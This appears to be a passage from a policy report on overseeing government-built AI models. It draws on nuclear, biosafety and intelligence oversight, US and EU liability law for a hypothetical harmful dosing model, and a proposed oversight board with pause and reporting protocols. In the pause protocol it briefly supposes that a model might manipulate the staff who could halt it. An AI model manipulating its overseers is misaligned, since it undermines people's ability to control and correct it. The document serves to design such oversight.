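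The Board has also found dangers that the Department had accepted. In 2008 the Department approved a safety analysis for the plutonium building at Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to that analysis, an earthquake followed by a fire could expose people outside the site to more than 100 times the radiation dose in the Department's own guideline. The Board objected in 2009. The Department accepted its recommendation, and the laboratory removed flammable material and strengthened the building.

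However, the Department can reject the Board's advice, as it did with a 2019 recommendation to better protect workers near the tritium plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. The Board could only ask for yearly progress reports, and the Department missed the one due in April 2026.

### Why the Department kept regulating itself

In 1995 an advisory committee that the Department had set up urged it to let outside agencies regulate nearly all safety at its nuclear sites. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, backed a plan to gradually transfer this job to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had regulated civilian reactors since Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission.

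The two agencies tested the idea at a few sites. The Commission concluded that it could regulate most of the Department's facilities without great expense or upheaval, but the Department concluded that the costs would outweigh the benefits. A later Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, dropped the plan in 1999, and Congress never passed the law that the transfer needed. The Department may have been right about the costs, but it was not a neutral judge of whether to give up its own powers.

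### The fight over access

In May 2018 the Department issued Order 140.1, which contained new instructions for dealing with the Board. Dan Brouillette, then the deputy energy secretary, said the old manual had blurred the line between the Department, which owned and regulated the sites, and its outside advisers. He had a point, because according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020), the manual said the Board could accept or reject the Department's plans, a power the law does not give it.

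But the order did much more than correct that mistake. The watchdog group POGO (2018) pointed out that the order defined the public as people outside the sites' boundaries, which would have stopped the Board from making recommendations about workers' safety. At a hearing that August, according to Insurance Journal (2018), the Board's staff said they had struggled since May to get information, including about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos. Department officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety.

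GAO later found that the order restricted access in ways the law did not. In December 2019 Congress amended the law to confirm that the Board's work covers employees and contractors, and limit the secretary's power to withhold information from it. The Department replaced the order in 2020, and the two agencies signed an agreement on access in 2022.

That settlement lasted until 10 March 2026, when two senior officials sent the Department's field offices a memo telling staff not to give the Board drafts of safety standards. They also told staff to withhold information and refer the request to headquarters if they thought a request might exceed the Board's authority. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reproduced the memo in a letter to the energy secretary, Chris Wright, and argued that Congress had already settled the question of drafts in the Board's favour.

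The two sides also disagree about weapons. The officials wrote in their memo that the Board has no role in the safety of atomic weapons, which is true for weapon design. The Board replied that it is entitled to any weapons information it needs for its other work, under the next sentence of the law, which the memo left out. At Pantex, that work includes making sure weapons don't detonate accidentally while they are being taken apart.

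The dispute soon stopped a safety review. The Board's staff were examining the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives at Pantex, because stray electricity in one of these explosives could be very dangerous. On 11 March, the day after the memo's date, NNSA, the Department's nuclear weapons agency, paused its help with the review. It said it was checking whether the Board had jurisdiction over the subject, and by July it had not answered.

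In a report to Congress that month, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) listed eight explicit refusals in six months and called its access problems "the most significant in its history". For example, NNSA had stopped sharing schedules of plutonium experiments in Nevada. The Department did not immediately respond to Exchange Monitor's request for comment. In late November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

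The reasons for the eight refusals matter for the exemption view. Officials said that a meeting was for NNSA's own people, that a document was a draft or for internal use, or that the material went beyond the Board's mission. None of the reasons the Board recorded was that its staff lacked clearance or might leak a secret. The Department was protecting its freedom to make decisions without an outsider watching, which is a different interest from keeping secrets from an enemy.

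### A board of one

The Board should have five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, but it has not had five since 2017. It needs three for a quorum. It had fewer than three from October 2023 to July 2024 and fell below three again in January 2025. Since October 2025 it has had one member, Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025).

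Without a quorum, the Board cannot hold hearings or issue formal recommendations, so the secretary no longer has to give public reasons for rejecting its advice. Some department officials also told the Board that they had left certain requests unanswered because it lacked a quorum. The Board replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members it has.

A 2019 reform helped to empty the Board. Some members had quarrelled so badly that the agency worked poorly, so Congress stopped members from staying on after their terms unless they were needed for a quorum. In October 2025 there was no quorum left to preserve, so the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, had to leave. Each term also starts when the previous one ends, even if the seat is empty, so Lee, whose confirmation was slow, took office nearly two years into her five-year term.

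The Board has lost much of its formal influence, but it can still report publicly what it is not allowed to see. Its staff, who numbered about 110 in mid-2025, can still inspect sites and write to the Department. In October 2025 the Board sent the Department a report on the Los Alamos plutonium building (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). Lee has also kept reporting refusals to Congress.

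### Rewriting the safety rules

While the Board was losing members and access, the Department was rewriting its own nuclear safety rules. NPR reported in January 2026 that officials had secretly revised the rules for new experimental reactors and shared them with the companies building the reactors, but not with the public. The Department was authorising these reactors itself, without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The officials who approved them worked for a department that was also trying to meet a public deadline of 4 July 2026 for getting at least three of them running.

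Other changes affect the weapons sites. According to the Los Alamos Study Group (2026), which campaigns against the laboratory's weapons work, Wright secretly agreed on 9 January to abandon the principle that exposure to radiation should be "as low as reasonably achievable". In August the Department announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four others. The Department says it is replacing procedural compliance with accountability for performance.

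A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) objects that the project ends standardised reporting of incidents and injuries, and asks the Department's acting inspector general to investigate. The Board had asked to see draft changes to the radiation rules by December 2025 and was still waiting in July. Some of the old rules may well have been wasteful, but no independent expert with the right clearances could say in advance which cuts were safe.

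### Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

In the United States, a laboratory must register with the government before it can work with anthrax, Ebola or other pathogens that could cause mass harm. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the health department, runs the licensing programme jointly with an inspection service in the agriculture department. Both departments also own such laboratories, which creates a conflict of interest. To address this, since 2012 the agriculture department has led inspections of the CDC's laboratories, and the CDC has inspected the agriculture department's.

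An accident at the CDC in June 2014 tested this arrangement. Staff at a high-security laboratory in Atlanta tried to kill anthrax bacteria with chemicals, then sent samples to colleagues who worked with fewer precautions. Some of the bacteria may have survived. The staff found out only because they had left test plates in an incubator about a week longer than planned, and something grew on them. Dozens of people may have been exposed, though nobody fell ill.

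The agriculture department's inspectors arrived within days of the accident. They found that anthrax was kept in unlocked refrigerators and that some disinfectant had expired. The CDC's director closed two laboratories and halted shipments from its most secure ones. Cross-inspection therefore produced a frank report on another department, but only after the accident. The same inspectors had been responsible for checking the CDC's laboratories since 2012 and had not prevented the accident.

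Congress's auditors criticised the programme in 2017 because it was still not structurally independent of all the laboratories it regulated. Two departments that inspect each other might also be lenient, since each knows the other will inspect it later. The 2014 inspection shows no sign of leniency, but journalists and Congress were watching.

Military laboratories are a better test of the exemption view, because the civilian programme covers them too. In July 2019 the CDC ordered the US Army's main biological defence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, to stop its work on the most dangerous pathogens after inspectors found that it could not reliably decontaminate its waste water. The laboratory improved its systems, resumed some work in November and returned to full operation in 2020. The CDC, a civilian agency, had stopped secret military research for months, and it declined to publish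 details, citing national security.

Outside oversight does not always find the danger in time. In 2015 a private company discovered live anthrax in a sample that Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, had sent out as dead. The Pentagon eventually found that Dugway had sent such samples to nearly 200 laboratories over about a decade, while the CDC was inspecting the site.

### The Nimrod crash

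On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, probably because leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died.

The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to find out why nobody had dealt with the hazard. He had access to the ministry's papers and staff, and his 2009 report criticised officers and companies by name. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a formal argument that the Nimrod was safe, but had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. Another company, QinetiQ, was supposed to check this work independently but failed to do so properly. Haddon-Cave thought most of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

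He also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation, during which senior officers paid more attention to budgets than to airworthiness. An internal air force team had warned in 1998 that shrinking resources and rising demands threatened safety, but little changed because the people with the expertise could not persuade those who controlled the money.

In 2010 the ministry followed his advice and set up the Military Aviation Authority. It is part of the ministry but separate from the commanders who fly the aircraft and the officials who buy them. It writes the safety rules, audits units and contractors, and can withdraw the approvals they need. Its head can take concerns to the defence secretary.

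The authority has been willing to embarrass its own ministry. When two Tornado jets collided off Scotland in 2012, killing three people, its published inquiry listed among the contributing factors the lack of a collision warning system, which the ministry had been slow to fit. This is some evidence for the exemption view, because it shows that internal oversight can work if the overseer has real power and a separate chain of command. But the ministry created the authority only after 14 deaths and a public report by an outsider.

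### Intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies have the best claim to secrecy, yet Britain and the United States both let judges see the agencies' operations. The main weakness of this oversight is that the judges depend on what the agencies tell them.

In Britain, a minister and a judicial commissioner must both approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants. In February 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioners that it had not been storing and deleting intercepted data as the law required. Some of its staff had known about the problem for much longer. The commissioners had therefore been approving warrants partly on the basis of false assurances. The chief commissioner, Adrian Fulford, called MI5's handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful", sent in inspectors and made further warrants depend on improvements. This power over future warrants gave MI5 a strong reason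 to fix its systems.

In 2011 the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled that part of an internet surveillance programme broke the Constitution, and the National Security Agency changed its procedures. But the court learned of the problem from the government, which had described the programme wrongly for years. The court also approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. He had no power to block a warrant, but he could read the files behind the applications and interview the people who wrote them.

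The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could read classified files and publish its conclusions, though it lacked a court's power and an inspector general's staff. In 2014 it reported that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records had made no concrete difference to any terrorism investigation it examined. Congress ended the programme the next year. The public had first learned of the programme in 2013 from Edward Snowden, an insider who worked for a government contractor, rather than from an overseer.

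In January 2025 President Trump removed the privacy board's three Democratic members, leaving it with one member. Like the nuclear board, it needs three for a quorum. A judge ruled in May that removing the two who sued was unlawful, but an appeals court let the removals stand while it considered the case. That January Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Energy Department's. A court later held that he had broken the law by dismissing the eight who sued, but it did not reinstate them.

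### What helped, and what made an overseer easy to weaken

In these cases, overseers found problems when they could look at the work itself, as inspectors did at Fort Detrick and Horowitz did with the surveillance files. A body that saw only summaries, such as the surveillance court, could approve something unlawful for years. Fixing a problem usually took either the power to stop the work or enough publicity to make Congress act. The nuclear and privacy boards relied on publicity, which worked well as long as someone in government wanted to avoid embarrassment.

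Boards whose members the president chooses proved easiest to weaken. He could leave seats empty or remove members until no quorum remained, without abolishing the boards or persuading Congress to change the law. Britain's chief judicial commissioner is harder to remove, because the prime minister generally needs a vote in both Houses of Parliament. A smaller US example comes from Hanford, a contaminated weapons site in Washington state. Local groups used to name their own representatives to its citizens' advisory board, but in 2026 the federal government decided to choose all the members itself, according to Cary, in *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford*.

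An overseer is also weak if the agency it watches can decide what falls within the overseer's remit. The law gives the nuclear board whatever access it "considers necessary", which is about as strong as such wording can be, but in March 2026 the board could enforce that right only by writing letters and reporting to Congress. The CDC, by contrast, could close the army's laboratory, so the army had a strong reason to let the CDC's inspectors in.

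These comparisons draw on a handful of cases and include only problems that became public, so they may miss disasters that overseers quietly prevented. They are still enough to reject the strong form of the exemption view. People outside the chain of command have inspected weapons programmes, pathogen research and intelligence agencies for decades, and the best-known failures came from too little oversight rather than from overseers revealing secrets.

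### Where AI differs

Unlike a nuclear weapon at Pantex, an AI model may be small enough for an inspector to carry out in a pocket. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill one terabyte, the capacity of a cheap portable drive. Each extra copy is therefore a serious risk, which is a good reason not to send the weights to an outside agency's own computers. Inspectors can still test a model inside the developer's building, on machines that let them ask it questions but not copy files.

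Keeping up with frequent model updates is a harder problem. US pathogen laboratories are normally inspected at least every three years, and a developer that updated its model every week would release about 156 versions in that time. The nuclear board's recommendations can also take years to carry out. In 2026 it was still waiting for the Department to complete promised work on a recommendation from 2020. A certificate for one version of a model may be of little use in judging the next, so the resident inspectors at Pantex are a more useful precedent than an occasional audit.

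The results of AI tests can be dangerous too. To find out whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, a tester has to try to get the instructions out of it, and a successful test leaves a written recipe. Thieves could also learn which model to steal, even from an announcement that a particular model has this ability. The nuclear board's law partly solves this by giving the overseer the sensitive material and forbidding publication. But the privacy board and Haddon-Cave got results largely by publishing, and an AI overseer could safely publish less.

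Outsiders get fewer accidental warnings from a secret AI programme than from a biological or nuclear one. Live anthrax grew on a forgotten plate in Atlanta, and a company in another state could detect it in a sample from Utah. Radioactive waste leaks into rivers and wells, where a neighbour or a state official can measure it. A dangerous ability in a secret model leaves no such trace until somebody uses it, so outsiders depend even more on being allowed to test the model. If a law copied the nuclear board's exclusion for weapons design and let inspectors check the data centre but not the model, they would miss most of the danger.

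## Who pays when a government-built model causes harm?

If inspectors miss a fault in a government-built model, the people it injures may learn of the fault only by going to court. A lawsuit can pay for their care and force a laboratory to hand over test records that no outsider has seen. Whether it does either depends on who built the model, who was hurt and where.

Suppose a US national laboratory trains a model to advise doctors on drug doses and gives it free to hospitals. The model overestimates how fast damaged kidneys clear a common drug, so it recommends doses that are too high. The overdoses injure 40 civilians in Ohio, five soldiers at an army hospital in Texas and 20 patients in Lyon, France. The patients might sue their hospitals, but an American court could decide that a doctor acted reasonably in trusting a federal laboratory.

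### Suing the United States

This section assumes for now that federal employees built the model. This could happen at the National Energy Technology Laboratory, the only one of the Department of Energy's 17 laboratories that the government itself runs.

Before 1946, the Ohio patients would have had no case. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a government without its consent, so injured people had to ask Congress for a private law compensating them. That year Congress passed the Federal Tort Claims Act, which Contino and Kuersten (2023) describe in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* as a limited waiver of that immunity. It lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence much as they could sue a private employer under state law. They must first file a claim with the agency for a specific sum, and they can rarely win more than that in court. A judge hears the case without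 a jury, and the employees themselves are immune.

Under a rule called strict liability, people injured by a company's defective product can often win without proving that the company was careless. The federal government cannot be held liable on that basis, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). The Ohio patients must therefore prove that someone at the laboratory was careless, and the laboratory will hold most of the evidence.

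Because the Act bars claims for misrepresentation, the government might also argue that the model merely gave wrong information. In 1961 the Supreme Court applied that bar to a couple who had overpaid for a house after a careless federal appraisal. The government's argument would probably fail here, because the patients could reply that they are suing over careless testing, and courts have mostly applied the bar to claims for financial loss.

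### Policy choices and broken rules

The discretionary function exception is a much bigger obstacle. It keeps the government immune when an employee makes a policy choice, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". The government has used it to defeat claims over radiation, asbestos and Agent Orange.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). Kevan Berkovitz caught polio from an oral vaccine he took in 1979, when he was two months old, and was left almost completely paralysed. His family alleged that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving the safety data required by law, and that another had knowingly released a batch that failed the standards.

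The Court asked whether a federal statute, regulation or policy prescribed what the employee had to do and, if the employee had a choice, whether it was the kind that rests on public policy. The family could sue because officials had no discretion to license a vaccine without the required data. By contrast, the Court had ruled in 1984 that victims of air accidents could not sue over the aviation regulator's system of spot-checking aircraft, because deciding how to assign a limited number of inspectors was a policy choice.

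The government is also not protected from lawsuits over carelessness that involved no policy decision. Courts have let people sue over a lighthouse the government failed to maintain and mouldy food at a naval base's shop. The table applies these rulings to the laboratory.

| What the laboratory did | Can the Ohio patients sue? |
|---|---|
| Knew the model's error rate and released it because it would help more patients than it harmed | Probably not |
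| Skipped a dosing test that a federal rule required before release | Yes |
| Ran the test and misjudged a borderline result | Only if the rule left no room for policy in judging it |
| Planned to check the kidney data, but an employee forgot | Probably |

The government does not have to show that the laboratory's managers actually weighed policy considerations, only that their decision was one where they could have. Judges presume this when the rules allow discretion. Only federal rules can remove that discretion, so the patients could not defeat the exception by showing that the laboratory had broken California's AI safety law. A few mandatory sentences in a set of guidelines may not remove it either.

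An agency that both builds models and writes the rules for them has some control over whether people harmed by those models can sue. A patient can sue if staff skip a test that the agency's manual says they "must" run, but probably cannot if the manual says "should". The order that launched the Genesis Mission did not require safety tests of the models, so it would give a patient injured by one of them little basis for a lawsuit.

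Congress made the exception because it did not want judges to second-guess political decisions, or officials to avoid sound decisions for fear of lawsuits. These reasons apply better to deciding how to spend a research budget than to deciding whether a model is safe enough for a hospital.

### Soldiers, foreigners and secrets

The five soldiers in Texas cannot sue the government at all. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court barred claims for injuries "incident to" military service, including one from a man who said an army surgeon had left a 30-inch towel in his stomach. Courts have since applied the rule to most medical care that the armed forces give their members. A 2019 law lets soldiers file malpractice claims with the Department of Defense, which decides them itself. The law covers mistakes by the department's medical staff, so it might help if a doctor should have noticed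 the wrong dose, but probably not if only the laboratory was careless.

The patients in Lyon cannot use the Tort Claims Act either, because it excludes any claim "arising in a foreign country". The Supreme Court applies this exclusion when the injury happened abroad, even if the careless act happened in the United States. One family sued because Air Force officials in California had let the mother travel, while pregnant, to a base in Spain with inadequate medical facilities. Her daughter was born there prematurely and injured. American doctors diagnosed the child's cerebral palsy only after the family came home, but a court still dismissed the claim, as Contino and Kuersten report.

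Even a patient with a valid claim may be unable to prove it if the evidence is secret. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after a bomber carrying secret equipment crashed and the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The justices upheld the government's refusal to release the report without reading it themselves. The report, which the Air Force declassified decades later, contained little about the secret equipment and a good deal about poor maintenance.

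A dosing model would normally contain no military secrets. But if the laboratory built it from a model tuned for weapons work, the government could plausibly refuse to disclose the training data. A judge might never learn whether the government refused for national security reasons or to protect the laboratory.

### When a contractor runs the laboratory

Contractors run the other 16 laboratories, and the Tort Claims Act doesn't cover contractors' mistakes unless the government supervises their daily work in detail. If a contractor's staff trained the dosing model, the patients would have to sue the contractor or show that a federal official was careless, for example by approving a release that a rule forbade.

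Suing a contractor has advantages because a contractor can face strict liability and a jury, and the *Feres* rule doesn't directly protect it. But the contractor may have a defence if it followed the government's instructions. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a drowned Marine pilot sued a helicopter manufacturer over an escape hatch that opened outward. The Supreme Court held that the maker of military equipment is not liable if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of the dangers it knew about. Courts have been less willing to extend this defence to civilian work.

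The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) keeps the government-contractor defence narrow even in a war zone. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan blew himself up, killing five people. The army found Fluor primarily responsible because it had failed to supervise him. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled when he confronted the bomber, could not sue the government, so he sued Fluor. By six votes to three, the justices let his claim go ahead because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the poor supervision.

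The Court repeated an example from *Boyle* that fits AI well. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only how much it must cool, the manufacturer is still responsible for making it safe. If the Department of Energy asked for a model that recommends doses and left the training and testing to the contractor, the contractor would probably have no defence. If the Department had instead dictated the training data and ordered the release after the contractor warned it about the kidney error, the contractor might escape liability. The Department would call its own decision discretionary, so the patients could lose against both.

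Justice Alito objected in his dissent that Fluor would blame the military at trial and might demand sensitive documents and question commanders. A laboratory's contractor would have the same reason to blame the Department. Such a defense could embarrass officials, but it could also reveal who decided to release the model.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026) makes such a trial more likely. GEO runs immigration detention centres, and detainees sued it over work for which they earned $1 a day. GEO relied on *Yearsley*. In that 1940 case, a contractor's dikes had washed away a landowner's property, but the Court protected the contractor because Congress had validly authorised the work. The justices held in *GEO* that *Yearsley* gives contractors a defence to liability, not immunity from suit, so a contractor whose *Yearsley* defence is rejected before trial usually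 cannot appeal until after the trial. They also stressed that the rule "will never shield unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*.

The patients in Lyon could also sue the contractor in the United States, though an American judge might send them to a French court if that was more convenient. Whoever won, taxpayers would probably pay, because the Department's contracts usually require it to reimburse laboratory operators for such claims unless their senior managers acted in bad faith.

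### Suing a foreign state

The patients in Lyon might instead sue the United States in France. Most countries now grant foreign states immunity for acts of government but not for commercial acts. If the laboratory had licensed the model to the Lyon hospital under an ordinary contract, a French court might well treat the licence as a commercial act. Immunity would be more likely if the two governments had agreed to share the model as part of a public health programme.

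Many countries also allow claims for personal injury on their territory, but this exception was made with car crashes in mind. Under a 2004 United Nations convention, which is not yet in force, at least part of the careless act must have happened in the country, and the person responsible must have been there at the time. The laboratory's engineers would not meet the second condition because they never left the United States.

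American patients would face similar problems if a foreign state-owned company trained the Ohio hospital's dosing model abroad. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 gives a company immunity if a foreign state itself owns most of its shares. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that owning them through another company is not enough. HUMAIN, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, might therefore have no immunity unless a court treated the fund as the state itself or HUMAIN as an organ of the state.

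A state-owned company that has immunity loses it for commercial activity with a sufficient link to the United States. Courts look at the nature of the act, not its purpose, so a state that sells a model to an Ohio hospital is acting commercially even if it wants prestige more than profit. A free download is harder to classify. Private companies also give models away, which suggests that doing so is commercial, but the state-owned company could argue that it did no business in Ohio and that the hospital's decision to use the model broke the causal link between the release and the injury.

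If the act was not commercial, the patients would need the Act's exception for injuries in the United States, and American courts generally require the whole wrong to have happened there. A man in Maryland sued Ethiopia, saying it had infected his computer with spyware, but a federal appeals court dismissed his claim in 2017 because Ethiopia's agents had acted from abroad. A claim over a model trained in Riyadh or Beijing would probably fail for the same reason. The exception also excludes discretionary decisions, so a foreign ministry could make the same argument as the American laboratory.

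### The European Union's new product law

EU law treats public producers more like private ones. Member states must write a new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It expressly counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

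Suppose now that a French public laboratory built the dosing model. The directive defines a manufacturer as any natural or legal person who develops a product, including for its own use, so it does not exclude public bodies. The European Court of Justice's *Veedfald (Approximation of laws)* (2001) supports this reading, although the Court decided it under the old directive. In that case, a Danish county owned two hospitals. One made a fluid for flushing kidneys before transplants, and the other used it on a kidney that Henning Veedfald was about to receive from his brother. The fluid was defective and ruined the kidney.

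The county argued that it had made the fluid for no economic purpose, because taxpayers funded both hospitals and Veedfald paid nothing. It also argued that the fluid had never left its control. The Court rejected both arguments. Public funding did not make the hospital a charity, and the county admitted that a private hospital would have been liable. If the French laboratory supplied its model only to state hospitals, it would probably be liable for the same reasons.

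The new directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A public body that posts a model online for anyone to download and asks for nothing in return, as Spain does with ALIA, may well be exempt. It could lose the exemption if it took users' personal data in exchange, for instance to train the next version on hospital records. It is also unclear whether a model counts as open-source software if its developer publishes the weights but not the training code or data.

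Under the directive, a company that builds a free model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects, but the original developer is not, even if that developer is a state. This rule is sensible for volunteers who write software, but harder to justify for a ministry that spent millions on a model and urged hospitals to use it.

French patients have another route to compensation. In a 2011 case about a boy burned by a faulty heated mattress in a Besançon hospital, the European Court of Justice let France keep its rule that public hospitals must compensate patients for harm from defective equipment even when the hospital did nothing wrong. If French courts apply that rule to software, the patients in Lyon could recover damages from their own hospital, including for harm caused by the American model, and French taxpayers would pay.

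People can also claim damages from a member state that breaks EU law. They must show that the rule was meant to give them rights, that the breach was sufficiently serious, and that it directly caused their loss. A state that missed the December deadline could owe compensation to someone who would have won under the new directive. A claim based on a regulator's failure to enforce the AI Act would be much harder, because the Court could easily hold that the Act protects the public in general rather than individual patients. In 2004 it held that EU banking law gave depositors no right to compensation for poor supervision, and in 2022 it held that limits on air pollution gave individuals no right to compensation either.

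### Waivers, funds and indemnities

Congress could waive the government's immunity for harm from its own models. It has waived immunity for hazardous waste, in the Federal Facility Compliance Act, and in 2022 for people exposed for at least 30 days to contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine base in North Carolina. The 2022 waiver includes veterans, whom *Feres* would normally have barred from suing. But the water was contaminated between 1953 and 1987, so some victims waited more than half a century. A waiver passed before any accident would be much more useful. It should cover injuries abroad and prevent the government from claiming immunity for a decision to skip safety tests by calling it discretionary.

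A compensation fund would pay victims without a trial. The closest precedent involves the Atomic Energy Commission, which both tested nuclear weapons in Nevada and decided what to tell people living downwind. In 1984 a judge found the government negligent in ten test cases, mostly about cancer. An appeals court reversed the ruling three years later under the discretionary function exception. In 1990 Congress set up a fund that paid $50,000 to each person who had lived in certain downwind areas and developed certain diseases. Congress later let the fund lapse, then revived it in 2025 and doubled the payment.

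Such a fund works best when experts can list in advance which injuries a hazard causes. They could easily list kidney damage from an overdose, but a general-purpose model can cause harm in ways that nobody has thought of. An agency that built a model also should not decide who gets paid for the harm the model caused. In the main US vaccine scheme, special masters attached to a federal court decide claims. The health department decides claims under a separate scheme for Covid vaccines and other emergency measures, which the department itself promoted. By 2025 that scheme had paid a few dozen of more than 13,000 Covid claims, but many claimants had missed its one-year deadline or lacked proof, so the figures don't show bias.

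The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 takes a third approach. Owners of nuclear power plants must buy private insurance and pay into a shared pool after a major accident. The Department of Energy promises to cover the nuclear liabilities of contractors at its own laboratories and weapons plants, up to a limit that is now roughly $16 billion per accident. Victims know the money exists, and after the worst accidents the contractors cannot use lack of fault as a defense. The law does not cover an AI model's bad advice. A version for AI would help the patients in Ohio and, if Congress allowed it, those in Lyon. The cap would matter only in a catastrophe, when victims would have to ask Congress for more.

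An indemnity also weakens a contractor's reason to be careful. Congress partly dealt with this in 1988 by letting the Department of Energy fine indemnified contractors that break its nuclear safety rules, though it exempted several non-profit laboratory operators until 2005. The Department therefore decides whether to punish contractors working on its own projects.

### Whether damages would make an agency more careful

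If each of the 40 Ohio patients won $2 million, the total would be $80 million. That could ruin a small company, and it is about 15 per cent of the $525 million that the government paid under the Tort Claims Act in the 2022 financial year. But the laboratory would pay almost none of the $80 million. The money comes from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation at the Treasury, so the laboratory's budget would be the same the next year. The patients also cannot win punitive damages.

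An official's own agency rarely pays the damages, which makes one reason for the discretionary function exception look weaker. Congress feared that officials would become too cautious if their decisions could cost the government money. A lawsuit can still put pressure on officials, because their managers have to give evidence, a judge may write that they were negligent, and Congress may ask questions. These pressures depend on a public trial, so a settlement or a state secrets claim can remove them.

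Congress could make the agency pay. Since a 2002 law, agencies have had to repay the Judgment Fund from their own budgets when they lose discrimination or whistleblower cases. The same rule for AI would give a laboratory's director a reason to delay a model they had doubts about. Britain's data protection regulator would object that this takes money from the people the agency serves. Capping repayments at, say, 5 per cent of the AI programme's yearly budget would reduce that problem, and taking the money from that programme would protect the agency's other work. Victims should still receive the full amount from the Treasury, whatever the agency repays.

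## Proposals for independent oversight of government-built models

Governments pay damages only after harm has occurred, and usually from a different budget than the laboratory's. Several researchers have therefore designed oversight bodies that could stop a government's model before it hurts anyone. Most of the designs are American, and most would restrain a project's managers more effectively than the president.

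### A board with power over the project

Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most detailed plan, which assumes that the US government has already brought AGI development into a single project. The project's technical staff would report to its leadership at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. They would also report whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list or "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms, grew by a set factor. When she wrote, OpenAI's rules used a factor of two, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's six. If a new model used 64 times the effective compute of the last, OpenAI's factor would trigger six reports, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two.

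The score for triggering a report would be lower than the score for triggering a pause, so leaders would have some warning. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy CRITIC, a US system that has carried urgent intelligence to the president since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. The project's version would send each message to the president and the oversight teams at the same time, so no manager could hold it back. But a danger that nobody had thought to list would not trigger a report until the next quarter or the next increase in computing power.

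Under the pause protocol, any technical employee could halt a training run by telling a designated colleague, who would carry out the instruction. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might then have an hour to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams, who would refer a credible threat to the board within several more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior approval. The president could also order a halt, but only the board could make the final decision to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse this power. As a fallback, she suggests letting staff request a pause instead, which would reduce the risk of sabotage but slow the response to a real emergency.

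The board would also vote before training starts, after its long first stage, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gets access to more systems. Each time, the technical team would present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptably low), and a supermajority would have to accept it. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and concludes that long pauses are likely.

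She would choose members much as the United States does for its Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, where by law no more than three of the five members may belong to one party. That board only gives advice, but an act of Congress would make the new board's decisions binding. The lack of a rule on who may dismiss members is a serious gap in her proposal, though even a written rule might not be enough to protect them. The law lets a president remove a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, yet President Trump dismissed commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without giving a cause.

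Two smaller teams would support the board. An audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. A risk team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint and would have no management role. It would be separate because the National Research Council warned, in a 1983 report on hazardous chemicals, that people who decide what to do about a risk may distort their measurement of it. The risk team's estimates would still be uncertain, because there is no established way to forecast an AI disaster.

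A special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, could conduct the audit. Inspectors general can subpoena records and report to Congress, but the president can dismiss them, as Trump did in 2025.

An employee who disagreed with a safety decision could take the dispute to a three-person panel from outside her chain of command, and appeal if she lost. A surrogate could speak for her to keep her anonymous, though colleagues on a small team might identify her from the technical details. Existing law protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to show for a risk that experts dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

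### Building and inspecting in separate institutions

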